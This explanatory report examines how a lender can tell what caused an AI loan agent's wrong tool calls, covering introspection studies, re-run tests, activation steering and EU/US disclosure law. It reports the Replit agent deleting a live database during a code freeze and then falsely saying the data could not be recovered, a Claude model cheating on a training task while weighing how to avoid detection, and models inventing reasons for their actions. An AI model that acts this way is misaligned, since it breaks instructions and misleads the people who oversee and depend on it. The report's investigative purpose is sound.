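The model's answer about whether it had meant the word depended partly on its real earlier state, but it made up its reason for the word. On this evidence, it is better to ask an agent "Did you mean to open that record?" than "Why did you open it?", at least in the original session. But a yes wouldn't tell the lender much about what caused the agent to open the record.

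### What the successes measure

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's main test merely by noticing that something is odd. Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to Claude's activations, so they ran the test on open models instead. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B showed much the same pattern as Claude, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections.

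The researchers then planted nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Both models still often reported an injected thought. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Opus 4.1 sometimes named the right concept, which a sense of oddity alone wouldn't explain. But a planted pattern for "dust" also makes the model more likely to write "dust", so naming the concept is less impressive than it first appears.

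Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. A model may therefore describe itself correctly using only information that an outside reader also has.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) report the best success rate in this line of work. They gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model, nine short numbered sentences and planted a pattern in its activations for one of them. The model then had to identify that sentence. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

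The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to find the altered sentence.

| Stage of the model's training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, when the network's settings were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The planted pattern evidently leaves an easily found mark that the network carries forward even if it has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can report such a mark without broad access to its own computation.

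The conditions were also favourable. The researchers planted a pattern four times the size of a typical activation and used the setting at which the released model scored best. When they planted a pattern of the same strength a few layers later, the score fell to 37.7%. Any slight preference the loan agent had for the first search result would be a much weaker influence, and no experiment here shows that a model can report an influence that weak.

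### Training a model to describe itself

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices by giving each attribute of an option a randomly generated weight. The models could then describe these weights accurately. Further training in explaining their choices improved the descriptions, and the improvement carried over to other complex decisions, including some the researchers had not trained them to make.

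This is the most encouraging result for a firm that wants its agent to explain itself, because the researchers knew the true weights and could check the models' answers against them. But as Singh and colleagues point out, the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. A loan agent might correctly report that it usually favours exact name matches and still be wrong about why it opened one particular record, which is what the lender has to explain.

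Comparisons between models have given mixed results. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same information. Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. They also found that models predict each other better the more alike they are, which could explain why a model seems good at predicting itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

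These comparisons suggest that the lender can check the agent's explanation by giving the same log to an unrelated model and asking it why the agent opened the record. If the unrelated model gives the same reason, that reason may still be correct, but the agent's account adds nothing the lender could not have inferred from the log.

Training a model to admit a fault is easier than training it to explain one. To admit that it broke an instruction, an agent has to compare its actions with the instruction. Both are usually in the conversation, but the cause of the breach may not be.

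### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code freeze" meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin questioned the agent and published its answers. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from his posts and replies by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

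The agent's account mixed several kinds of statement, which held up very differently.

| What the agent wrote | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It had deleted production data | Masad confirmed this |
| It had acted without permission and against instructions | This agrees with Lemkin's account of the freeze |
| It had destroyed every version of the database, and a rollback was impossible | Lemkin ran the rollback and recovered the data |
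| It had "panicked" when its queries came back empty | Neither the recovery nor Masad's statements confirm it |

The claim about the rollback appears in a post by Lemkin that the AI Incident Database reproduces. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Masad also said that Replit had backups. The false claim about the rollback mattered most in practice, because a customer who believed it would have given up on his data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

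The agent was reliable about what anyone could check against the conversation, and wrong about the state of a system outside it. Its claim that it "panicked" is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware quotes the word from the same confession as "a catastrophic error in judgment". People write such things after serious mistakes, so a model trained on human text could produce them whatever caused the deletion. The empty query results may have been a real cause, which someone could have tested by rerunning the agent from the same point with normal results.

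Replit's repairs didn't depend on the confession. The company separated development databases from production ones automatically, improved the rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. In the confession, as published, the agent blamed its own judgment. The repairs suggest a more useful explanation, which is that an agent used for development could write to a live database.

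According to a description of the rollback feature quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covers the AI conversation. A firm that restores its data this way should copy the trajectory first, or it may lose the record of what the agent did.

### People invent reasons too

In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Although the pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked directly. The loan agent made a similar mistake if it opened the namesake's record because that record came first, then gave the matching name as its reason.

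Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases apply common beliefs about why anyone would make such a choice, rather than looking inward. Observers who are only told about the situation often give the same reasons. Anthropic's researchers offered a similar explanation for Claude's account of how it did the sum.

In a study of "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Claude's explanation of "bread" follows the same pattern.

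People often make up explanations for their decisions without knowing it. This is a reason to trust people's explanations less, but it doesn't make a model's explanations more accurate, so it doesn't justify accepting them just because firms and courts accept people's. Lenders already act on this to some extent by keeping files and having a second employee review decisions instead of relying on what a loan officer remembers.

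The researchers deliberately chose causes that few people would suspect, so the experiments also don't show that people are usually wrong about themselves. A loan officer who says she refused an application because the debts were above the limit is very likely right, and the file will show whether the debts were that high. An agent that gives the same reason should be believed about as much, provided that someone checks the file.

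People who give more weight to a person's account than to a model's often point out that a person can be questioned over time. An investigator can return to the loan officer next week and compare her answers with each other and with how she handled other cases. A model can answer a thousand questions in an hour, but answers drawn from the same log are not independent evidence, because they can all repeat the same wrong guess. Repeated questioning has a similar weakness with people, whose memories can shift to fit what the questioner suggests. In both cases, most of the useful evidence comes from the comparison with other conduct, which a lender with good logs can make more easily for an agent than for an employee.

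Responsibility is a better point in people's favour. A loan officer who gives a false account can lose her job, and one who says "I always match the date of birth" has committed herself to doing so. The model loses nothing, and its statement doesn't bind its next run unless somebody adds it to the instructions. But punishment gives people a motive to lie as well as to be careful, and it can't help them identify causes they never noticed. The people who praised the wrong photograph were sincere, and they wouldn't have learned why they had preferred the other one by being threatened. The lender also has to answer to the customer whether an employee or an agent opened the record.

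The loan officer's advantage over the model in memory is smaller than it seems. She was there and remembers some of what she noticed and doubted at the time, while a model in a new session has only the log. But human memory is partly reconstruction, and a complete trajectory preserves every word the model received, which no employee could recall. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" suggests that a model still in the original session can also draw on some of its earlier internal state. However, the loan officer carries what she learned from this case into the next one, while a model does so only if the harness stores it.

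The best reason to ask for more evidence about an agent's decision than about a loan officer's is that the lender can get it. If the lender has stored the complete input and still has the same version of the model, it can rerun the agent from the point before it opened the file, with the two records in the opposite order and no memory of the first attempt. It can repeat this as many times as it likes, which is impossible with a loan officer.

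## How to test what caused a tool call

An investigator can test whether a factor caused a tool call by changing that factor and checking whether the agent still makes the call. Because runs can differ by chance, the investigator can use a re-run test, which involves starting the agent many times from the same stored point, with and without the change, and comparing how often it makes the call.

### A re-run test, step by step

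1. Restore the situation just before the call. The same version of the model needs the same complete input, tool schemas and settings.
2. Replace the real tools with stand-ins that return the stored results. Otherwise each run would search the credit agency again or write to the applicant's file.
3. Run the agent many times with nothing changed and count how often it makes the call.
4. Change one thing, such as the order of the search results, and run the agent the same number of times.
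5. Compare the two rates and calculate how much of the difference chance could explain.

The unchanged runs show whether the restoration worked. If the agent never repeats the original call in 200 of them, either the call was rare, with a probability below about 1.5%, or the stored state lacks something the model had at the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program for such tests. Because hosted models don't reproduce their output exactly, the program reports how often a replay repeats the original action. At any step, it can have the model choose again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or swap in another model.

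The unchanged runs also show how often the agent would have done better on a second try anyway. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock figures. Their program restored each run by repeating every earlier action and checking that every result matched the original exactly. They selected 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat, but agents restarted at a random step with nothing changed still succeeded 27.7% of the time. An investigator who had edited an instruction before one of those successful restarts might have wrongly credited the edit.

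In one of these failed runs, the agent had sent an email that didn't meet the task's requirements. A model that analyzed the run attributed the failure to an earlier refund and proposed a different amount. In five reruns with each amount, the agent succeeded three times with the original and never with the new one. Five runs is a small sample, but only the comparison with the unchanged runs showed that the proposed fix might be doing harm.

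### A worked case

Suppose the lender has added the second credit search described earlier, which accepts a date of birth, and kept the old one, which accepts only a name. The agent still uses the old search for a later applicant. The old search was first in the list of tools, and the lender wants to know whether that affected the agent's choice. The lender restores the state from just before the call and runs the agent 400 times.

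| Order of the tools | Runs | Agent chose the old search | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, old search first | 200 | 164 | 82.0% |
| Reversed, old search second | 200 | 71 | 35.5% |

The difference is 46.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the lender repeated the whole test, is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200 + 0.355 × 0.645 / 200) = 0.043

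A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 8.5 points, on each side of the estimate, from about 38 to 55 points. With 20 runs of each kind and similar rates, it would have extended from about 20 to 73 points.

This is good evidence that the order of the tools was a cause, since changing it changed the probability of the choice. The test covers only this request, tool list and model version. The agent still picked the old search in 35.5% of runs when it was listed second, so something else about that tool, perhaps its description, also leads the model to choose it.

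The applicant will want to know whether the order made the difference in her case. The rates can't settle that, but they limit the possible answers. We can imagine matching each run in the original order with a run that has the same random draws but the reversed order.

- The agent chose the old search in 164 of the original runs. It could have made the same choice in at most 71 of the matching runs, so it would have switched in at least 93, or 57% of the 164.
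- Only 129 of the reversed runs avoided the old search, so it could have switched in at most 129, or 79% of the 164.

If nothing else distinguishes her run from the others, the probability that the reversed order would have changed the choice is between 57% and 79%, before allowing for sampling error. The lender can say that the order probably made the difference, but not that it did. Another thousand runs would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't eliminate the gap between the two limits.

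A firm that runs its own model could try to actually match the random draws between two versions of a run. Shah found that a local model repeats its output exactly when it has a fixed random seed, the number that determines its random draws. But he thinks matching the draws between the two versions is hard, because the model's input differs after the change.

### Testing the choices in the loan case

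The refusal followed from three choices, which the lender can test separately. In the earlier log, the namesake's record came first in the search results, the income field had no unit, and a timer started validation before the agent had written its figures.

| Choice | Change | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Put the applicant's record first | Runs in which the agent opens the namesake's record |
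| Format | Rename the field "annual_income" | Runs in which the agent writes 4,000 |
| Stage | Add an instruction to write the figures before validation | Runs in which the agent does so |

In each test, the lender should restart the agent just before the choice and stop it just after. If the agent continues to the lending decision, it makes every later choice again. Shah points out that an irrelevant early step can then appear to matter, because restarting there gives the agent another chance at the step that did matter. For example, restarting before the agent reads the applicant's address would lead to some approvals, but only because the agent would sometimes go on to open the right record.

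The lender also has to decide which factors to test. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) give a reason to be careful about choosing the parts of the log that look important. They had an agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. They then deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and re-ran the rest of the search. They counted a document as useful if, on balance, removing it made the answer worse, the next search worse or the search longer. They compared this with how much the document helped a model that was given only that document and the question.

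Across 23,322 observations, the two measures were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. About 36% of the documents helped the agent but not the isolated reader. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that named her but didn't mention a party allowed the agent to search for the answer. Similarly, the loan application doesn't contain the credit agency's debt figure, but the name on it determines what the agent searches for.

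The exact share is uncertain. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested only one agent, and they set the temperature to zero instead of repeating each run many times, so some of the small effects may be noise. Their method also removes one document at a time, which can hide a cause when a second document contains the same information.

### When correcting one error changes nothing

To find out which errors caused the refusal itself, the lender can correct them one at a time and leave the others unchanged. It doesn't need the model for this, because the decision stage is ordinary software that calculates a ratio. Assume that whoever handles a validation flag corrects the income but doesn't look at the credit record.

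| Corrected | Debt ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600% | Refused |
| Record only | 360% | Refused |
| Format only | 50% | Refused |
| Stage only | 50% | Refused |
| Record and format | 30% | Approved |
| Record and stage | 30% | Approved |
| Format and stage | 50% | Refused |
| All three | 30% | Approved |

Each of the three single corrections still ends in refusal. Someone who ran only those tests could conclude that none of the errors mattered.

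The refusal was overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. As the first section showed, either wrong figure was enough to cause it, so removing only one would not have prevented it. The misread income got through only because the format was wrong and the figures arrived too late for the check.

This is why a factor can be an actual cause even if changing it matters only together with other changes. That definition needs a limit, because correcting the record, the format and the spelling of the applicant's street would also lead to approval. The usual limit is that every change in the set must be necessary for approval. Correcting the record and the format meets this condition, and so does correcting the record and the stage. The street spelling is excluded because correcting the record and the format is enough without it. The errors in the record, the format and the stage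 were therefore all actual causes of the refusal.

Starting with a correct application and putting the errors back one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. The wrong record alone leads to refusal. The wrong format alone doesn't, because validation catches it, and late figures do no harm if they are correct. The test therefore finds the wrong record but misses the other two errors. To find those, the lender has to test combinations of errors. Three possible errors give 2³ = 8 combinations, but ten give 1,024. At 200 model runs per combination, ten errors would require 204,800 runs. An engineer might first group the errors by the figure they affect, here debts and income, and then test the groups.

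Some researchers use Shapley values, the idea behind the SHAP method described in the first section, to divide credit among interacting causes. For the loan, the investigator makes the three corrections in every possible order and notes which one turns the refusal into an approval. Correcting the record does this in four of the six orders, correcting the format in one and correcting the stage in one, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But if the lender treats format and stage as a single income error, the shares become 1/2 for the record and 1/2 for the income. Because the shares depend on how the investigator counts the errors, a lender shouldn't present them as shares of blame. Shah's program estimates Shapley values by sampling, and it recovered the correct values in an artificial example with two known causes. Shah did not validate it on the failures of real agents.

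The loan case has no single decisive step, so methods that look for one can go wrong. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and runs the rest again to find steps whose replacement turns failure into success. Shah's simpler method names the last step at which a fresh choice could still have made the run succeed. Once the loan agent has copied the namesake's debts, no choice about the income can save the application, so this method would identify the record and miss the income field. The lender would then repair only the search, and the next applicant's income could go into the wrong field again.

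A correction can work without identifying the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had 13 models each propose one replacement action for every failed run. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over unchanged restarts, but 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. When one model diagnosed the same failures again, it chose the same step only 74% of the time.

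A model's choice can also have more than one sufficient cause. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent that picks its next action from a list. They added random noise to the model's internal representation of the list while it was making valid choices. The noise changed the choice only when the information was available nowhere else. In half of these steps, the agent had used the same item before and recovered it from its record of past actions. Similarly, the loan agent may have opened the namesake's record both because it came first and because an instruction favoured records with recent entries. If either reason was enough on its own, reversing the order alone would not change which record the agent opened.

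### Changing the model's activations

A re-run test changes the model's input, but researchers can also change the model's internal computation. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations for every token. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and token, and lets the model continue. If the output switches, the copied activations carried information that caused the change.

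In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) used this method to study why a model calls a tool instead of answering in text. They built 500 pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. The model, Qwen3-8B, began a tool call when the verb was one like "write" and answered in text when it was one like "discuss". They kept only pairs in which changing the verb had this effect.

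They used 300 pairs to develop the method and 200 to test it. Copying the layer 24 activations at the last prompt token from a "write" request into its "discuss" partner made the model begin a tool call in every test pair. They then averaged the difference in these activations between "write" and "discuss" requests to get a single list of numbers, the tool-call vector. Adding it to the activations produced a call in all the "discuss" cases, and subtracting it prevented the call in all the "write" cases.

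The results were weaker when the researchers applied the same vector to longer, more realistic conversations. These were recorded customer-service sessions for a telecoms company, with 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history.

| Change at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B | Tool-call vector | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted when the model was about to call a tool | Stopped 36.7% of calls | Stopped 1.5% |
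| Added when the model was about to answer in text | Produced a call in 70.0% of cases | Produced a call in 0.0% |

The random vectors matter because any large disturbance might change a model's choice. Here they did almost nothing, so the effect depended on the direction of the change, not just its size. But 63% of the calls still happened after the subtraction, so either other influences were enough to support them or the change was too small. Across the seven models in the study, subtraction stopped 36.7% to 97.0% of calls, and addition produced calls in 7.5% to 92.0% of cases.

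The study also found that much of the tendency to call tools came from the standing instructions. With a neutral request and the full instructions, the average probability of a call was 85%. It fell to almost zero when the researchers removed the template that shows the model how to format a call. So if an agent calls a tool when it should have asked the customer a question, the firm might check the standing instructions before the customer's wording.

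The tool-call vector explains little about the loan case. It concerns whether to call a tool, not which tool to call, which record to open or what value to write. All three of the loan agent's errors were in the content or timing of calls it needed to make. Gong and colleagues also did not test whether the calls were appropriate or their arguments valid.

### From tool choice to one particular decision

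In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) influenced which tool a model picks by adding to its activations, a technique known as steering. They averaged the model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool, then subtracted one tool's average from another's. Adding the difference to the model's activations pushed it from the first tool towards the second.

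In tests on eight models with 15 invented tools, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. With real services from ToolBench, it worked in only about a third. The method usually moved the call to the right subject area, such as finance, but could not select the intended service within it. This was partly because the change affected only the first token of the tool's name, which those services shared. The method also failed every time with "send_email" and "send_message", whose averages were nearly identical. The lender's two credit searches could well be that similar.

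The same averages can help predict mistakes. When a request was about equally close to two tools, the model was more likely to choose the wrong one. Given one wrong and one right call, this signal ranked the wrong call as riskier 61% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) similarly reads from two open models, before they act, whether a tool is needed and how risky the call would be. Such signals could help a lender decide which calls a person should check, but neither explains why a given call was wrong. Explaining the 4,000 would require controlling the values that a model writes into a tool's fields, which Wu and colleagues tried and failed to do. They also did not test steering inside a working agent.

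Aghzal and colleagues studied the case closest to an ordinary agent failure. Their agent, also built on Qwen2.5-7B, worked on live websites, and 32.6% of its 2,071 actions named a button or field that wasn't on the page. For example, it might try to type into a search box on a site that had none. The researchers tried several methods on these errors.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict the error from activations before the agent writes anything | Ranks an invalid action above a valid one 80% of the time |
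| Steer the activations away from the error | Corrects up to 85% of invalid actions, spoils 7% of valid ones |
| Strengthen or weaken the parts of the model that seemed responsible | Corrects at most 8.9% |

Steering can correct an action without revealing what led to it. When the researchers presented the same list of actions in a slightly different format, steering lost much of its effect, which suggests that it depended partly on the formatting. The low figure in the last row matters more for an explanation, because if a few parts of the model had produced the error, adjusting them should have fixed it more often. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many parts and that their tools can detect and correct a decision without explaining how the agent reached it.

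Steering is also risky as a repair. If 100 of 10,000 actions were wrong, steering all 10,000 at these rates would correct about 85 and make nearly 700 correct ones wrong. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found existing steering methods unreliable in realistic tasks. With Qwen3-8B, one method was slightly better than a written instruction at deciding whether to call a tool, ask a question or decline (42.0% correct against 40.5%), but clearly worse on the follow-up (16.3% against 24.5%).

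A different approach is to translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description preserved. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports two uses on the company's own models. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. The descriptions also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English questions in other languages.

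A natural language autoencoder could in principle describe the model's activations just before the loan agent opened the record. But a description can rebuild the activations well overall and still contain a wrong detail. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, because nobody can rule out that it reflects something in the model's computation. A lender should treat the description like any other stated reason and use it to decide what to change in a re-run test. If it mentioned "the first result", for example, the lender could reverse the order of the results and count how often the agent still opens the same record.

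### Who can use each method

A firm that rents a model through an interface usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The activations and the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay on the provider's computers. Gong, Wu and Aghzal and their colleagues all worked with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could apply its method to Claude because it owns the model.

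| Method | What it requires | Firm that rents a model | Firm that runs an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the refusal with corrected values | The lender's own software | Yes | Yes |
| Re-run test | Complete stored input and the same model version | Yes, while the provider offers that version | Yes |
| Re-run test with matched random draws | Control over the random seed and the server | Usually no | Yes, within limits |
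| Warning signals from activations | Access to activations | Usually no | Yes |
| Activation patching and steering | Ability to change activations during a run | Usually no | Yes, with specialist staff |

The lender that rents its model can therefore still run the tests that bear most directly on the refusal, but it has to pay for them. If the conversation before a choice is 20,000 tokens long, 400 runs use 8 million input tokens, although a provider may charge less for repeated text. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the lender can restart the model before it reasons but can't change one sentence of that reasoning to see what follows.

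Anthropic has released code and a public demonstration of its method for several open models, so the lender could study one of them instead of the rented model. The result could suggest a factor to test, but it wouldn't be evidence about what the rented model did, because findings from one model may not hold for another. The effect of adding the tool-call vector varied more than tenfold among the seven models that Gong and colleagues tested, and Wu and colleagues failed to transfer a direction from one family of models to another.

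The lender could also ask the provider to examine the activations. The provider would need the complete stored input and the same version of the model, and the lender could independently check the answer only with its own re-run tests. If the lender ran an open model, it wouldn't have to rely on the provider, but having the activations wouldn't by itself give it an explanation. Aghzal and colleagues had full access to their agent's activations and could still explain only part of why it chose as it did.

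## What a firm must tell the affected customer

Unlike the lender, the woman it refused can't rerun the agent, so she learns only what the lender tells her. The law sets the minimum it must disclose. Legislators mostly had credit scores and fixed formulas in mind when they wrote these rules, so she has a right to reasons for the refusal but not to an account of each tool call.

In the EU, the customer's rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and perhaps from the AI Act. In the US, they come mainly from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it in 2025.

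| Law | When it applies | What the firm owes | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest | One month from the request, extendable by two | Complaint to the data protection authority, court action, compensation |
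| GDPR, Article 16 | The firm holds inaccurate personal data | Correction | Without undue delay | Same |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Complaint to a market surveillance authority |
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | Refusal of credit or other adverse action | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | 30 days from a completed application | Damages; action by regulators |
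| Fair Credit Reporting Act, section 615(a) | Adverse action based on a credit report | The agency's name, any score used, and the rights to a free report and to dispute it | None stated | Mostly action by regulators |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and its logic, a hearing for her views, human intervention, a chance to contest | One month for access requests, extendable by two | Complaint to the regulator, court action, compensation |

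### The EU right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, if the law authorizes it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

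Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarify what this means for lending. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency calculated a score and a bank then refused a loan. The agency argued that only the bank made decisions, but the court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that this applies if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

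In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided how much a firm has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it disclosed a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

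An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that the customer could check the agency's answer.

The CJEU did not adopt that list. It held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. But the complexity of the operations doesn't excuse a firm from explaining them.

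According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand the decision and challenge it. In the loan case, the lender can't meet this duty by sending the applicant the complete log, however useful the log is to an investigator. It also can't just pass on the agent's sentence, "The name matches the application", because a convincing reason isn't enough if the agent followed some other procedure.

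The CJEU also suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That works well when the data are right, but here it could seriously mislead her. The lender's software recorded debts of 24,000 a year, so an income of about 55,800 would have brought the ratio down to the 43% limit (24,000 / 0.43 = 55,814). If the lender tells her this, she will compare it with the 48,000 a year she really earns and conclude that she falls short. The statement is correct, but she would not learn of either error from it. The lender needs to give her the figures it used as well as the ones that would have changed the result.

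She can ask for those figures separately. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data, and the court treats checking the data's accuracy as part of this general right of access rather than the right to know the logic. But if the copy shows "Income: 4,000", she will recognize her monthly pay and see nothing wrong. The copy helps only if it also shows that the software treated the number as annual income.

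The debts are also the namesake's personal data. The lender can tell the applicant that the debts belong to someone else, but since the two women share a name, even this reveals something about a person she might be able to identify. If a firm thinks an explanation would expose another person's data or a trade secret, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A lender that regards its agent's instructions as secret would therefore have to submit them to the authority or a court too.

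EU lending law may help her more quickly. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2008, a lender that refuses credit because of a database search must tell the consumer, immediately and free of charge, the search result and which database it used. Here the result is debts of 2,000 a month, which she would recognize as wrong. The directive's replacement, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, is due to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

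### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act already applies

The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, in Article 86 (current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a firm bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in all but one of the categories listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

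It is debatable whether the loan agent falls under Annex III, which covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness. The agent collects figures and ordinary software calculates the ratio, so the lender could argue that the agent does preparatory work, which the Act can exempt. However, the agent's figures determined the result, and the exemption isn't available for systems that profile people.

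The date Article 86 starts to apply is also uncertain. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but left Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, unchanged. As a result, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements for systems listed in Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027.

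On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, because Article 86 isn't among the parts the legislators named for delay. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the same date before the Omnibus passed. The legislators cited missing technical standards and national authorities as the reason for the delay, but a lender can explain a refusal under Article 86 without either.

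The argument for December 2027 seems stronger. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111(2) also supports that date. It applies the Act to most high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterward. So even in 2028, the lender might have no duty under Article 86 for an agent it put into service in 2026. That would depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. The Omnibus doesn't expressly resolve any of this, so a court may have to decide.

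This matters less in practice because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organizations, interprets this in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever a person can get an explanation under the GDPR. A contribution published by AlgoSoc similarly argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR's.

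Article 86 could still help an applicant when an employee makes the final decision, because the decision is then not solely automated. But under the *SCHUFA* judgment, the GDPR might still apply if the employee merely follows the software's ratio. BEUC wants EU guidelines under which firms would explain such decisions without being asked. A firm that thought it owed no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. The customer could then complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

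The Omnibus did not change the GDPR's rights to access, correction and human intervention. The Commission has proposed separate amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The US notice of refusal

In the US, section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application, even if she doesn't ask. If the lender refuses credit, its adverse action notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. If she requests them, the lender has 30 days to answer. Saying that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough.

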